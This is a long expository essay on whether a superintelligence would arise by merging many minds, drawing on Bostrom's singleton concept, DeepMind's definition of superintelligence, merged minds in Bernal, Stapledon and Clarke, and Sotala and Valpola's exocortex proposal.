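# Whether a superintelligence would form by merging many smaller minds

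## What merging into one mind would mean

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans, or large groups of them, at almost all cognitive work. Most discussions of how one might come about describe a single machine that improves until it surpasses everyone. The novelists Olaf Stapledon and Arthur C. Clarke instead imagined advanced minds eventually joining into one. The question here is whether many people, many machines, or a mixture of the two would merge in this way, or whether intelligence would stay spread over separate minds, however capable each became.

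George Dyson, a historian of technology, wrote two questions while drafting the introduction to *Darwin Among the Machines*, his history of the idea of a global machine intelligence: "Do we remain one species, or diverge into many?" and "Do we remain of many minds, or merge into one?" Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, reports them in *Many Species, One Mind*.

Crossing the two lines gives four futures. Kelly calls one species with many minds the official future, in which people take up genetic improvements, keep interbreeding and stay individuals. With one species and one mind, people join through electronic links into a single "suprahuman". Many species with many minds is the world of *Star Wars*, where humanity splits into new breeds, some of them part machine. In the fourth future, many species with different bodies share one mind. Kelly finds this the scariest of the four and the hardest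 to picture, and its dark version is the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs every species it meets. He had long favoured many species with many minds, but after reading Dyson he came to favour many species with one mind.

Dyson suggested in correspondence with Kelly that some force or balance of forces may lead species to diversify and minds to unify. New species form by disconnecting from one another, and this has been very successful in biology. Communication networks make connections, and human groups that cut themselves off, such as isolated religious communities, have generally failed. Dyson's father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, attributed that failure to a lack of room on one planet and expected cultures to split freely in space. This evidence suggests that people who can talk to one another tend to keep talking, which is far from merging into one mind. Kelly partly concedes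 this when he says that his One Mind would be a composite of many minds, a kind of mind for which no word exists yet.

### Authority, goals and thought

"Merging" can mean at least three things: one top authority over many minds, one set of goals, or one stream of thought. Two imaginary research institutes illustrate the differences, one in Nairobi that works on malaria and one in Lima that works on crops that survive drought.

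The two institutes begin by sharing an archive, so each can read all of the other's papers, data sets and failed experiments. H. G. Wells hoped for a worldwide archive of this kind. In a passage that Schneider (2024) uses as the epigraph to a paper on AI and collective intelligence, Wells foresaw the whole of human memory being open to every individual, called it an "all-human cerebrum", and named Peru among the places that could hold a full copy. Even with a shared archive, nobody in Lima knows what Nairobi has found until somebody looks it up, and the institutes still have two missions and two directors, so they have not merged in any of the three senses.

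Next, the institutes' funders give them one budget and one board. The malaria researchers still want the money for malaria and lobby for it, but they comply when they lose the vote. This is one authority over many minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for the extreme case. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The institutes' board is far from a singleton because governments have authority over it. A world government would not be one either if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

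The definition of a singleton does not require one mind. A democratic world republic would qualify, even if its citizens pursued conflicting ends. Bostrom (1998) wrote on a mailing list that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind". He also counts as a singleton a world in which all sufficiently advanced individuals have come to hold the same values, even if they have no government, because the values and the people who hold them together amount to an agency in his broad sense.

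Now suppose the two institutes tire of their yearly quarrel over the budget and dissolve. A new institute replaces them, and its charter combines their aims into one, which is to save as many lives as possible, counting deaths from malaria and famine equally. Goal merging means replacing several agents with one that pursues an agreed combination of their goals, and it happens here if the staff adopt the charter's aim as their own. Merging differs from sharing a board in how the staff would respond if a donor offered the malaria team a large sum to leave and work on malaria alone. Under a common board, the team would want to accept, and someone would have to stop it. Under the charter, everyone, including the malaria team, would want to accept if and only if the money would save more lives overall.

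Minds that merge their goals would still each have a private train of thought. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* considers emulations, which are copies of a human brain's working that run on a computer. Because an emulation is software, anyone who has one can easily copy it, and the copies then diverge as their experiences differ. Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Thousands of emulations in such a group could share one purpose while thinking separately.

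Fusion is the joining of two or more minds so closely that they share thoughts and memories as one mind does. For the institutes, it would mean a single memory and a single attention. When a technician in Nairobi notices that mosquitoes avoid a certain plant, the breeder in Lima notices it too, without being sent a message, much as a person who sees a dog and hears it bark notices one dog. This is the closest of the three to what Stapledon and Clarke imagined. Parts of minds could also join. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes a world in which people upload their minds to computers and engineers then isolate single cognitive modules and connect them to modules from other uploads. He calls this scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers" and counts it among the outcomes to avoid.

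The institutes passed through these stages in one order, but the stages don't have to happen in that order. Nairobi and Lima could fuse into one institute among hundreds, with authority over nobody else. A fused mind could also have conflicting desires, as a single person can want both to keep a job and to leave it. And one authority can coexist with plurality, the lasting existence of many minds with separate goals and judgement, as it does in Bostrom's world republic. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), defines a multipolar scenario, the opposite of a singleton, as a situation where no single agent takes over the world. A multipolar world could consist of five enormous fused minds that distrust one another.

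Critics and defenders of these ideas sometimes misunderstand each other because they switch between the meanings. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) objects to Bostrom's prediction of a singleton. He argues that several superintelligences might cooperate and share, since cooperation is a mark of intelligence. This is a good objection to the picture of one machine that destroys its rivals. But machines that cooperated well enough to make their highest-level decisions jointly would themselves be a singleton by the 2005 definition, so part of the dispute is about what "singleton" means.

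### What counts as a superintelligence, and in what form

It is similarly unclear whether a group counts as a superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". It could be one computer, a network of computers, or cultured brain tissue. But Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. He argued that although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one brain in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

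In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind have since reserved the term "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. To illustrate the scale, they describe a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts can use only 2010 technology, so the threshold doesn't rise as tools improve, and the experts can't build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

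They also allow that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances of a model running in parallel. They set a high threshold for superintelligence partly to avoid having to decide where an individual ends and a collective begins, which is sensible for their purposes. By their definition, then, a very large, well-run group of minds could be a superintelligence without merging at all.

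Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence, and Chen's (2023) reader's notes in *From HLAI to Superintelligence* preserve much of the book's wording. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a brain emulation running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. The usual comparison is with the gap between humans and other animals, which the animals could not close even with more time.

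A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. It does best on problems that people can split into parts, work on in parallel and check independently. Corporations come closer to this form than to the other two, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any human group so far.

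Adding more minds does not give the same benefit as making one mind faster. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one. Organisations also tend to be slower than their members. A shop assistant can stop a thief as fast as anyone can, but only because the company decided months earlier to put somebody by the door.

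Bostrom held that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks finds this odd. He argues that although processors have become enormously faster, AI improved because of better theories and algorithms and larger capacity, not because of speed alone. That history is arguable, and it answers a slightly different claim from Bostrom's. Bostrom's claim was that a fast enough researcher would have time to invent a better mind, not that speed itself turns into quality. If he is right, the form in which superintelligence first appears does little to determine its final form, and a collective might later build a single mind, or a single mind might build a collective.

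### Bandwidth and latency

Whether a set of parts works as one mind or as a committee depends a good deal on the links between them. Bandwidth is the amount of information a link carries per second. Latency is the time a signal takes to get from one part of a system to another. The two vary independently. A lorry full of hard disks can carry far more data per second than an old telegraph line, but its data takes much longer to arrive.

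The brain does well on both. Bostrom estimated its internal traffic by multiplying four rough figures: 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, 5,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons) for each, 100 signals a second at each synapse, and 5 bits a signal. The result is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits a second, which he rounded to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. He thought the true value could not be much higher, and might be much lower because neurons duplicate one another's signals. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, based on the retina.

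Speech at 150 words a minute, typed out as plain text, is about 120 bits a second. Even using Moravec's figure, and counting an operation as roughly one bit, a brain moves nearly a trillion times more information within itself than two people exchange by talking. The comparison is uneven because it counts every synapse but only one conversation, but the gap would still be very large after a substantial correction.

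The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal on one crosses the brain, which is some 15 centimetres wide, in a little over a millisecond. A neuron firing at its peak rate of about 200 times a second leaves five milliseconds between firings, which is enough time for a signal to cross between distant regions on the fastest fibres and a reply to return. Many fibres are far slower, but the delays mostly stay within tens of milliseconds. *Superintelligence 5* estimates that the parts of a digital mind could signal about two million times faster than neurons do, which would let such a mind spread much wider before delays stopped its parts from working as one mind. The section on distance covers how much wider.

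A faster cable between Nairobi and Lima would not fuse the institutes, because the people at each end would still take in words at reading speed. AI systems don't have that limit. Genewein and colleagues note that copies of one model can pool the numerical adjustments that training makes to it. They sketch two societies that could result, without choosing between them. In one, huge numbers of near-identical agents share knowledge continuously and cooperate to an extreme degree, somewhat like the Borg. In the other, very diverse systems organise themselves through something like a market.

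### Which arguments bear on which meaning

Signal delay matters most for fusion, because the parts of a single stream of thought must respond to each other while the thought is still under way. Minds governed by a shared charter can communicate much more slowly. Delay might therefore limit the size of a fused mind without affecting merged goals. A singleton lies somewhere in between. It can work through rules agreed in advance, but Bostrom allows for separate singletons in regions too far apart to affect one another.

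Arguments about bargaining concern goals and authority. Agents that gain more from a binding agreement than from a fight have a reason to merge their goals or accept a common ruler, but this gives them no reason to share a memory. It is less clear which kind of merging economies of scale favour. If large systems do more thinking for the same cost, that favours one large system, which might be a fused mind or one owner with a million separate copies.

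Experiments on teams of AI agents bear on the collective form of superintelligence. They test whether separate judgement adds anything that a single system using the same resources would lack. If it does, merging the minds would lose that benefit, and even a singleton would have reason to keep many separate minds under it.

Resilience matters in all three meanings, but what fails is different in each. A corrupted memory would spoil a fused mind, while a mistake in a charter would misdirect everyone who had adopted it as their own purpose. A singleton's top authority could go bad and take the whole civilisation with it. States that stagnate today lose people and ground to their neighbours. Bostrom, who thinks a singleton is more likely than not, grants that a bad one would have no neighbours to compete with it.

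## Merged minds in Bernal, Stapledon and Clarke

J. D. Bernal's nonfiction book *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) gives one of the earliest detailed accounts of how minds could physically join. In it, people give up most of their bodies and then connect their brains. Bernal, a crystallographer still in his twenties, asked readers to treat the account as a fable because surgery and biochemistry were too young for anyone to predict the details. Olaf Stapledon, who had trained as a philosopher, published the novels *Last and First Men* in 1930 and *Star Maker* in 1937. Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* appeared in 1953.

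The merging in all four books counts as fusion because the members share thoughts and memories. They only sometimes have common goals and a common authority as well. Some of Stapledon's most completely fused minds spend thousands of years trying to destroy one another.

### Bernal's compound mind

Bernal began with the individual brain. He argued that civilised workers live mainly by thinking, while their limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in their food. Once a person's body failed, surgeons could keep the brain alive in fresh blood, as experimenters had already done with a dog's, and connect its nerves to machines. The brain might then see in infra-red, pick up radio directly and work tools from far away. People would live normally for 60 to 120 years before the operation, which would postpone death by 300 years or perhaps 1,000.

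The same surgery makes it possible to join brains. A device that connects to a nerve in one person's brain can pass the signal on to a cell in another's, by wire or by radio. Bernal thought people would at first do this to share thoughts more accurately and efficiently when they worked together. The connections would then tend to become permanent, until several brains worked as one organism. He did not explain why people would stay connected, when those who can telephone one another at any hour mostly hang up once they have finished.

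He did explain why the members would stay distinct. Connections within each brain would be denser than connections between brains, so each brain would mostly carry on its own mental life and turn to the others for some common purpose. On this account, the boundary between two minds lies where communication becomes sparser.

The argument holds only if brains stay compact, and Bernal did not expect them to. Later in the same chapter, he describes the brain separating into groups of cells, or even single cells, spread over a considerable space and linked by complicated connections, with synthetic parts gradually replacing living ones. In such a brain, there is no obvious reason for connections within one person to be denser than connections between two people. Bernal never addressed what would then keep the members separate.

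Members of the compound mind would feel one another's feelings directly and hold their memories in common, whereas people now can only describe theirs. Death would also matter less, because each brain's memories and feelings would pass almost completely into the common stock before it died, and a younger brain would take its place. Barring a cataclysm, the compound mind would be immortal.

Bernal saw that joining a compound mind might look like a way of cheating death. He replied that each brain would feel itself part of the whole more completely than the most fanatical believer feels part of a sect. Even if he was right about how the members would feel, that doesn't settle whether a dying brain would live on in the compound mind or only leave a very full record of itself there, which some readers would not count as survival.

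Bernal expected the members of a merged mind to divide the labour, with some keeping the others in working order and some specialising in receiving sense impressions. This would create a hierarchy of minds, which he thought was better called "complex" than "compound". In a later chapter he wrote that such close contact would weaken the individual ego for the first time, and that each member would have to find some balance between its own personality and the corporate one. He compared this to the way sexual impulses already push a person out of isolation towards somebody else. He also expected people to take the surgical steps without thinking through their effect on the mind, which might wreck the whole organism or enlarge its powers in unforeseen ways.

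### Minds with a radio range

Stapledon had read Bernal's book and thanked him in the preface to *Star Maker* for ideas about artificial planets. He did not mention joined minds there, so the acknowledgement does not show that he also took those from Bernal, and Stapledon's joined minds are much stranger than Bernal's.

*Last and First Men* is a history of eighteen human species, told by a member of the last one. The first joined minds in the book are Martian. In *The Martians*, Stapledon describes a living thing made of free-floating particles, each far smaller than a bacterium, which together form a small green cloud. The particles communicate by radio waves instead of nerves. Stapledon compares them to mobile wireless stations, and the nerves of an earthly body to telephone wiring. One particle's signal is feeble, but many together can stay in contact with parts that have drifted a considerable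 distance.

Larger minds evolved in stages. At first the particles went their separate ways after dividing. Later they stayed in radio contact with their offspring, and then whole groups stayed in contact with the groups that had split off from them. The range of contact grew at every stage until the whole planet could act as one individual, which it does only on matters that concern the species. A Martian is normally a single cloudlet, but in a public crisis it suddenly finds itself thinking as the mind of its race.

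War brought about the last stage. One Martian race became able to act as a unit before the others did, and it used the advantage to exterminate them. Stapledon's argument is that groups that coordinate better defeat groups that coordinate worse, so unity spreads by selection whether or not anybody would have chosen it. But selection for military coordination also produced a military mind, and the common mind of Mars stayed that way long after the wars were over. It was capable in social, military and economic organisation but out of date in everything else. New ideas started with private individuals and reached the common mind only after most individuals had picked them up from one another.

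Stapledon also attributes the failure to the Martians' nearly identical characters. When they join, they pool what they perceive, think and want, but these are so similar in each of them that the group mind is bigger than any individual without being wiser. A proofreader who misses a certain kind of misprint will not catch it by reading alongside a thousand copies of himself. The Martians could not see this because they had persuaded themselves that radio unity was the measure of a being's worth. They still had thoughts that did not fit the common mind, and were horrified when they noticed them.

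In *Earth and Mars*, distance lets a Martian colony on Earth change its common mind, which the Martians on Mars could not do. The colonists discover that humans are intelligent, which Martian doctrine denies because humans are solid animals that cannot sense radio. They also notice that private individuals do all the useful research. They conclude that their revered common mind is little more than what the least of their thoughts have in common, and they set out to remake it. Over the centuries it drifts so far from the common mind on Mars that Mars destroys the colony and settles Earth again. This cycle repeats several times in three hundred thousand years, until humans end it with a germ that wipes out the Martians on both planets and nearly wipes out humanity.

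Stapledon's two minds, one on Mars and one on Earth, had the same origin, the same biology and at first the same beliefs, yet they became enemies. They separate because the colonists live among facts that do not fit the home planet's thinking. Stapledon never blames signal delay, but he plainly assumed that the two planets would have separate minds, and once they did, nothing kept their goals the same.

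In Stapledon's *Star Maker*, an Englishman's mind leaves his body and travels among inhabited worlds, entering the minds of the natives. Some of these worlds have intelligent flocks of birds. Strong gravity there allows only small creatures to fly, and floods from enormous tides make flight very useful. A brain big enough for human thought would be too heavy to lift, so the birds, each no bigger than a sparrow, share a single mind by radio. The mind lasts as long as the flock stays within about a cubic mile. A bird carried off by a storm is left with only reflexes, all directed at getting back to the flock.

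Elsewhere, on large dry planets, no flying creature can be bigger than an ant, and swarms of insect-like creatures share minds in the same way. A swarm's city covers about an acre to a depth of two feet. The insects farm and manufacture consciously but without understanding the purpose, and the swarm's mind no longer notices this work, much as a person does not notice digestion. Individual insects die and others replace them while the mind goes on, potentially for ever, with memories that fade the further back they reach. This matches Bernal's claim about replacement, except that the insects have no personal memories worth saving.

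When a swarm grows it founds colonies, and a colony beyond its parent's radio range becomes a new individual, so the range limits how large a mind can be. None of the other books contains such a clear rule for the size of a mind. Stapledon simply chose the ranges, a cubic mile in one case and an acre in another. The section on distance works out what ranges are possible with real signals.

Bird-clouds can also merge with one another, and they have to guard against it because one flock's radio can swamp another's. On the world that Stapledon describes most fully, a party that wants a single world-mind goes to war with a party of individualists, who have artillery and poison gas. The world-mind party broadcasts so powerfully that the individualists' minds fall apart. The victors then destroy the birds bred for war and reorganise the rest into new clouds loyal to the world-mind. Unity again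 comes by conquest, and although most of the defeated birds survive, the individual minds they formed are gone.

### Why the Last Men stay different from one another

The narrator of *Last and First Men* belongs to the eighteenth human species, which lives on Neptune. It has a million million members, who live on average for nearly a quarter of a million years. In *The Last Men*, Stapledon explains that the earlier species who designed them wanted to produce minds of a higher order than their own. The designers knew that a single brain could not safely grow past a certain weight, so they planned a mind that would run on many separate brains, joined by radiation.

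They also knew of the Martian failure, and to avoid it they built the new mind on small groups of people who differ from one another as much as possible. Each group has ninety-six members, drawn from many "sub-sexes" that vary widely in temperament, roughly as meditative, active, artistic and highly strung people vary now. Each member's brain has a special organ that takes a different form in each sub-sex and is useless on its own. When all ninety-six organs work at the same time, they produce a single electromagnetic system, and the group wakes up as one person.

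Stapledon sharply distinguishes the group mind from communication. All the Last Men can share experiences by what he calls telepathy, which in the book is a kind of radiation, and they use it for everyday conversation with anyone on the planet. This sharing does not make them a group mind. That also requires special organs, and members different enough for the organs to do different jobs.

The members' minds merge only temporarily. While merged, each member perceives the world from all ninety-six bodies at once. Their own bodies carry on with work, leisure and even intelligent conversation in deep absent-mindedness, but an unfamiliar emergency usually ends the merger. Afterwards the members forget most of what they understood, though they remember what it implied for how they should live. Members usually stay in a group for at least ten thousand years. Over time a group may replace every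 member and remain the same person, enriched by the memories that newcomers bring.

Very rarely, the groups combine into a mind of the whole race. The first such union lasted about a month, the time Neptune's moon takes to orbit the planet. The group minds had already specialised for different functions in it, as individuals are specialised for functions within a group. In this state a person sees the whole surface of the planet at once and remembers the species' entire past as their own. The members come back with an impression of great beauty and some horror, but can put very little of it into words.

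The Last Men share their goals all the time. Every individual puts the good of the race above private wishes without any struggle, and society needs no police. Yet Stapledon writes that serious conflicts used to break out between the population as individuals and the same population joined in group minds or the racial mind. A proposal that seemed right to people when joined could seem wrong to them the next morning, and the conflicts became rare only as individuals learned to trust judgements they could no longer follow.

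Distance limits these minds too. The crews of Neptune's spaceships spend much of their time beyond the reach of telepathy, and so become a separate class. Half of one crew die on the longest voyage ever attempted, and the survivors come home terrified of the stars and refuse to take any further part in the race's shared mental life. A disaster that is about to kill the whole species finally stops the Last Men. They are calm about it, although they had hoped to go much further.

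### Telepathy without distance

*Star Maker* changes the mechanism that joins minds once its explorers begin to meet other travellers. The birds and insects have radio with a fixed reach, but the telepathy that connects the explorers, and later whole worlds, works across the galaxy and even across time. When the explorers fail for a long while to contact minds in other galaxies, the narrator attributes this to their own parochialism rather than to any limit imposed by space.

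The Englishman's first companion is Bvalltu, who lives on a planet much like Earth. As they travel, their memories and temperaments run together, and they sometimes wake as a third mind that is more lucid than either. More explorers join, and eventually the narrator speaks as a communal "I". Stapledon then asks whether the many people became one person with one stream of experience, or remained many people with exactly similar experiences. The narrator answers that he does not know, and suspects that the question has no meaning.

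He says that each member's former life stays vivid, and that the communal mind values it because only in those private lives did anyone struggle for something with limited knowledge and a real chance of failure. In matters of affection the explorers remain separate people who can like and criticise each other, but when they try to understand the universe, they think as one. So a merged mind could work as a single mind in some activities while its members stay distinct in others.

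Whole planets wake in a similar way, but few get that far, because most intelligent races destroy themselves, stagnate or die in some accident. A small number reform their societies until every person has a secure living and a role that suits them, and only then can a world-mind appear. Stapledon names three conditions for it: people must be as closely integrated as the parts of a nervous system, telepathy must have advanced a long way, and most individuals must have a breadth of knowledge that nobody on Earth has. The wish for community drives the process. In this typical case the minds join without conquest, as the last stage of a long moral improvement.

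The most important of these worlds is home to two species that live in partnership, a large one that resembles a fish and a small one that resembles a crab or spider. The small partner once rode on the large one's back. They fought a ruinous war when industry gave one side the advantage, rebuilt their partnership, and developed telepathy first within each couple and then across the whole population. Much later, the small partners are scattered over many planets, while some fifty billion of the large ones stay in the ocean of the home world and combine everyone's experience into a single racial mind. Although this mind has a centre, partners still have to meet physically from time to time.

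In Stapledon's *Star Maker*, distance limits spaceships but not telepathy. The fastest ships reach nearly half the speed of light, so crossing the novel's galaxy, which is ninety thousand light-years wide, would take at least two hundred thousand years. Stapledon mistakenly attributes this speed limit to "relativity effects". Relativity forbids a ship to reach the speed of light but sets no barrier at half of it. Bodies in the novel are subject to something like ordinary physics while minds are exempt, and every joined mind that spans more than one planet depends on that exemption.

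Both kinds of travel contribute to the book's great disaster. In a few highly developed worlds the longing for community becomes an obsession. The communal mind suppresses whatever does not fit the common culture, then sets out to give that culture to everyone else. Stapledon calls these worlds mad but admits that their madness is hard to recognize, because they have excellent social orders, sincerely mean well, and believe themselves sane and virtuous. The narrator is more than once nearly persuaded that they are right. Mad and sane worlds each come to think, with regret, that the other is corrupt, and the mad worlds then attack.

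Nobody inside a mad world can correct it. Stapledon contrasts it with a nation gripped by war fever, whose citizens are mostly sane in private life and may come to their senses. In a mad world, the common purpose has reorganised the members' minds, so appealing to them is like asking a maniac's brain cells to make a stand for gentleness. This also implies that merged minds are fragile, a point the section on survival takes up. The mad worlds form rival empires, each sure it has a mission to unify the galaxy, and fight until one masters the rest. A league of sane worlds opposes them, but it is divided and bad at war. The partnership of fish and spiders eventually breaks the empires by telepathy, without an army.

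The peaceful society of worlds that follows wants to wake as a single galactic mind, but cannot yet do so because there are far too few inhabited worlds and they are not diverse enough. Stapledon makes the same point on a smaller scale with the Martians and the ninety-six. The worlds respond by building and populating artificial planets in great numbers. They also discover, after terrible losses on both sides, that the stars are alive and have minds. The galactic mind that eventually wakes includes stars as well as planets.

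Other galaxies have been waking too, and their minds join into a cosmic mind. By then the universe is old, many of its galaxies are dead and energy is running short, so Stapledon describes even this last mind as stunted. It does encounter its creator, the Star Maker, who inspects the cosmos with detachment and goes on to create others.

### Clarke's Overmind

Clarke openly admired Stapledon. A Spanish edition of *Last and First Men*, *La última y la primera humanidad*, carries his remark that no book had made such an impression on his imagination, and in 1948 he invited Stapledon to lecture to the British Interplanetary Society. *Childhood's End* shares so much with the two Stapledon novels, including an end of humanity in which it passes into a larger mind, that the debt is hard to doubt, though Clarke's praise alone does not prove that he took the idea of a merged mind from *Last and First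 Men*.

In Clarke's novel, aliens called the Overlords arrive over Earth's cities and govern the planet for about a century. They end war, bring prosperity and forbid humans to travel to the stars. Then a small boy begins to dream of distant worlds, which the Overlords recognise as real. Soon almost every child under ten has changed in the same way. The children stop responding to their parents, act in unison and gain power over matter. Adults are unaffected because their minds have already set. The Overlords gather the children on one continent, and the rest of humanity dies out.

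The children are on their way to join the Overmind, a being that has absorbed many races and no longer needs matter. An Overlord named Rashaverak explains the process to the dreaming boy's father by comparing human minds to islands that seem separate but rest on the same bedrock. If the sea between them vanished, there would be one continent and no more islands. He says openly that the children will lose their individuality. In Bernal the members keep a life of their own, and in Stapledon they come back from the joined state to their gardens and their friends. In Clarke the merging is permanent, and by the end the children are no longer separate individuals.

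In Clarke's *Childhood's End*, humanity's children join the Overmind because the human race has latent mental powers that would have emerged anyway, and because the Overmind wants to grow. The Overmind sends the Overlords ahead to make sure that each new race reaches the transition intact. Karellen, the Overlords' governor of Earth, says their rule also protects other minds, because a race that developed such powers without supervision might have become a kind of cancer among minds and poisoned others far beyond its own planet. Nobody asks the children or their parents whether they want this, and the last of humanity watches as the children use up the Earth when they leave.

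Clarke's Overlords are far more intelligent than any human being and have a longer history, but they cannot join the merged mind because their species lacks whatever trait merging requires. One of them likens his people to midwives who are themselves barren. This bears on whether advanced minds must end as one, because Clarke treats intelligence and the capacity to merge as separate things. The Overlords regard their inability to merge as a tragedy, but their civilisation of separate individuals is stable and capable.

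Clarke followed Stapledon in letting minds, but not ships, reach across space faster than light. A young man stows away on an Overlord ship to their home world, forty light-years away, and returns having aged only a few months while eighty years have passed on Earth, as relativity requires. The dreaming boy sees much more distant planets without leaving his bed.

The first edition of *Childhood's End* carried a notice saying "The opinions expressed in this book are not those of the author." Clarke later explained that he had just published a hopeful book on space travel and did not want readers to think he now believed the stars were closed to humanity, so the notice was not mainly about the Overmind. In a foreword written decades afterwards, he said that the evidence for the paranormal, the means by which minds join in the novel, had impressed him in the early 1950s, but that he had since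 become an almost total sceptic.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, held almost the opposite view of what happens to the members. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he argued that evolution is drawing human minds together towards a final point of unity, and that "union differentiates". Cells in a body become more distinct from one another as they combine, and he expected people joined by love to become more themselves. The cells are a weak example, because a liver cell is more specialised than a free-living one but much less able to live by itself.

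### What the fiction takes for granted and what it argues

The largest assumption in these books is that thoughts can travel without delay. With ordinary signals, a question would take ninety thousand years to cross Stapledon's galaxy, and the stars that make up his galactic mind would move in the time it took to complete a short thought. Without instantaneous telepathy, his joined minds could extend only as far as a radio field reaches, so the largest would be about the size of a planet, and the universe would contain a great many of them.

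Stapledon also assumes that a joined mind would understand things its members could not understand by talking to one another. His narrators say that this happens but that they cannot describe it. He makes a good argument that a joined mind needs members who differ, because people who share the same blind spots gain little by pooling what they see. But difference is just as useful to separate people who disagree and compare notes. To show that fusion adds something, he would have needed to say what the ninety-six can work out when joined that ninety-six well-chosen colleagues in easy contact could not, and neither he nor Clarke attempts this.

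Immortality similarly depends on replacing members rather than fusing their minds. Bernal's compound mind, the insect swarm and the group of ninety-six all outlive their members by replacing them one at a time and handing on what they knew. A university does this too. It is a group agent, an organisation that has goals and makes decisions as a unit, and it can last for eight centuries without merging its professors' minds. Fusion would, however, hand on far more of what each member knew, including feelings that nobody writes down.

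The designers of the Last Men have the most practical argument for linking minds. They had reached the largest brain that a body could safely carry, so they linked brains to get past that limit. The same limit applies more severely to the bird-clouds. The argument is sound for any creature that has to carry its brain, but weak for a mind that can simply be built larger, as Bernal expected once people stopped needing bodies.

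Stapledon's argument against unity is better than most of his arguments for it. The common mind of Mars wins its wars and then ignores its best thinkers, and the mad empires have no citizens left who could notice that something has gone wrong. In both cases, the trait that made the group powerful also removed its means of finding mistakes. Because these histories are invented, they show only that the mechanism is coherent, not how often it would operate. But readers can recognise the first half of the mechanism from real armies and governments, whereas they have seen nothing like the telepathy.

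Only Bernal asked directly whether corporate personalities would go on combining until there was a single intelligence, or whether separate complexes would multiply, evolve differently and come into conflict. He thought that spatial considerations on the whole favoured many minds, though he did not explain them. He accepted that enormous improvements in communication and in people's capacity to behave rationally might outweigh them.

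## The case that linked minds would fuse

Bernal said very little about how a device that joins two brains would work. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) try to work out what it would have to do. They imagine artificial links between brains, similar to the links within each brain, that would eventually make anything one person can consciously recall available to the others. They also allow for looser versions in which the brains only exchange information now and then.

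Their example is an economist who joins with a physicist. A phenomenon in economics may be connected to one in physics in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both fields would notice. The two could find the connection by talking, but one of them would first have to guess which parts of their subject were worth explaining. They would not have to guess if their minds were joined. This at least outlines an answer to the question Stapledon left open, of what a joined mind could work out that good colleagues in easy contact could not.

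### Growing a second cortex

The model for the link is the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to control severe epilepsy, and laboratory tests suggest that each half then has its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola propose the reverse, connecting two brains densely enough that a single conscious process should appear with access to what both know. They guess that this would take at least millions of connections. Of the implants they cited in 2012, a device that let a paralysed person move a robotic hand by thought had 96 electrodes, and the cochlear implants that help deaf people follow speech had about 20. They thought that reaching the necessary number was a matter of scaling up.

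Even if a direct link between two people's brains worked, the brains would probably share one focus of attention, so the two people could attend to only one thing at a time. Disconnecting them would cut each person off from anything stored only in the other's brain. Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer to link brains through an "exocortex", an artificial extension that works as an extra patch of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

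First, a person gets their own exocortex. This depends on the cortex using roughly the same method everywhere, so that engineers would have only one to copy. There is some evidence for that. When experimenters rerouted the nerves from young kittens' eyes into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part developed visual representations. Mice, which normally see two basic colours, could distinguish more after researchers gave them the gene for a third pigment.

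The exocortex then has to join in the person's attention. Sotala and Valpola use the theory of biased competition to explain how it could. Each area of the cortex settles on one interpretation of its own input, and when several are possible, signals from other areas help determine which one. Because every area influences the rest, they tend to represent the same object at the same time, and we experience this agreement as attending to something. An exocortex would become part of the mind once it had enough connections with the cortex for each to influence the other's interpretations in this way.

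At first, neither the brain nor the exocortex could interpret the other's signals. They would have to learn from experience, which would take at least days and more likely months or years. Memories might meanwhile spread into the exocortex, much as the brain moves long-term memories from the hippocampus, where they first form, to the cortex. If the original brain declined with age, more and more of the person would run on the exocortex.

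Two people would link their exocortices only after that. Sotala and Valpola suggest a standard interface that each person learns once and can then use with strangers, as people do with a language. They also think an exocortex could run several trains of thought at once, which the brain apparently cannot do because the trains would interfere with one another. The trains would share one store of memories, because the exocortex would combine the changes each train made to connection strengths.

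A standard interface lets people exchange sensations and ideas very fast, but it may not merge their minds, since speakers of a common language stay separate however well they know it. To form one mind, the two exocortices would presumably have to go through the same slow mutual learning that each went through with its own brain. Nobody knows whether two adult brains, which associate different memories with every signal, could complete that process. Sotala and Valpola admit that they pass over most of the practical difficulties.

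Linking emulated brains would not require surgery. If the brains of Albert and Bob run on one computer, a programmer can add a connection from a neuron in Albert's brain to a neuron in Bob's as easily as one between two of Albert's own. Learning to use the new connections would still take time, but less on a fast computer.

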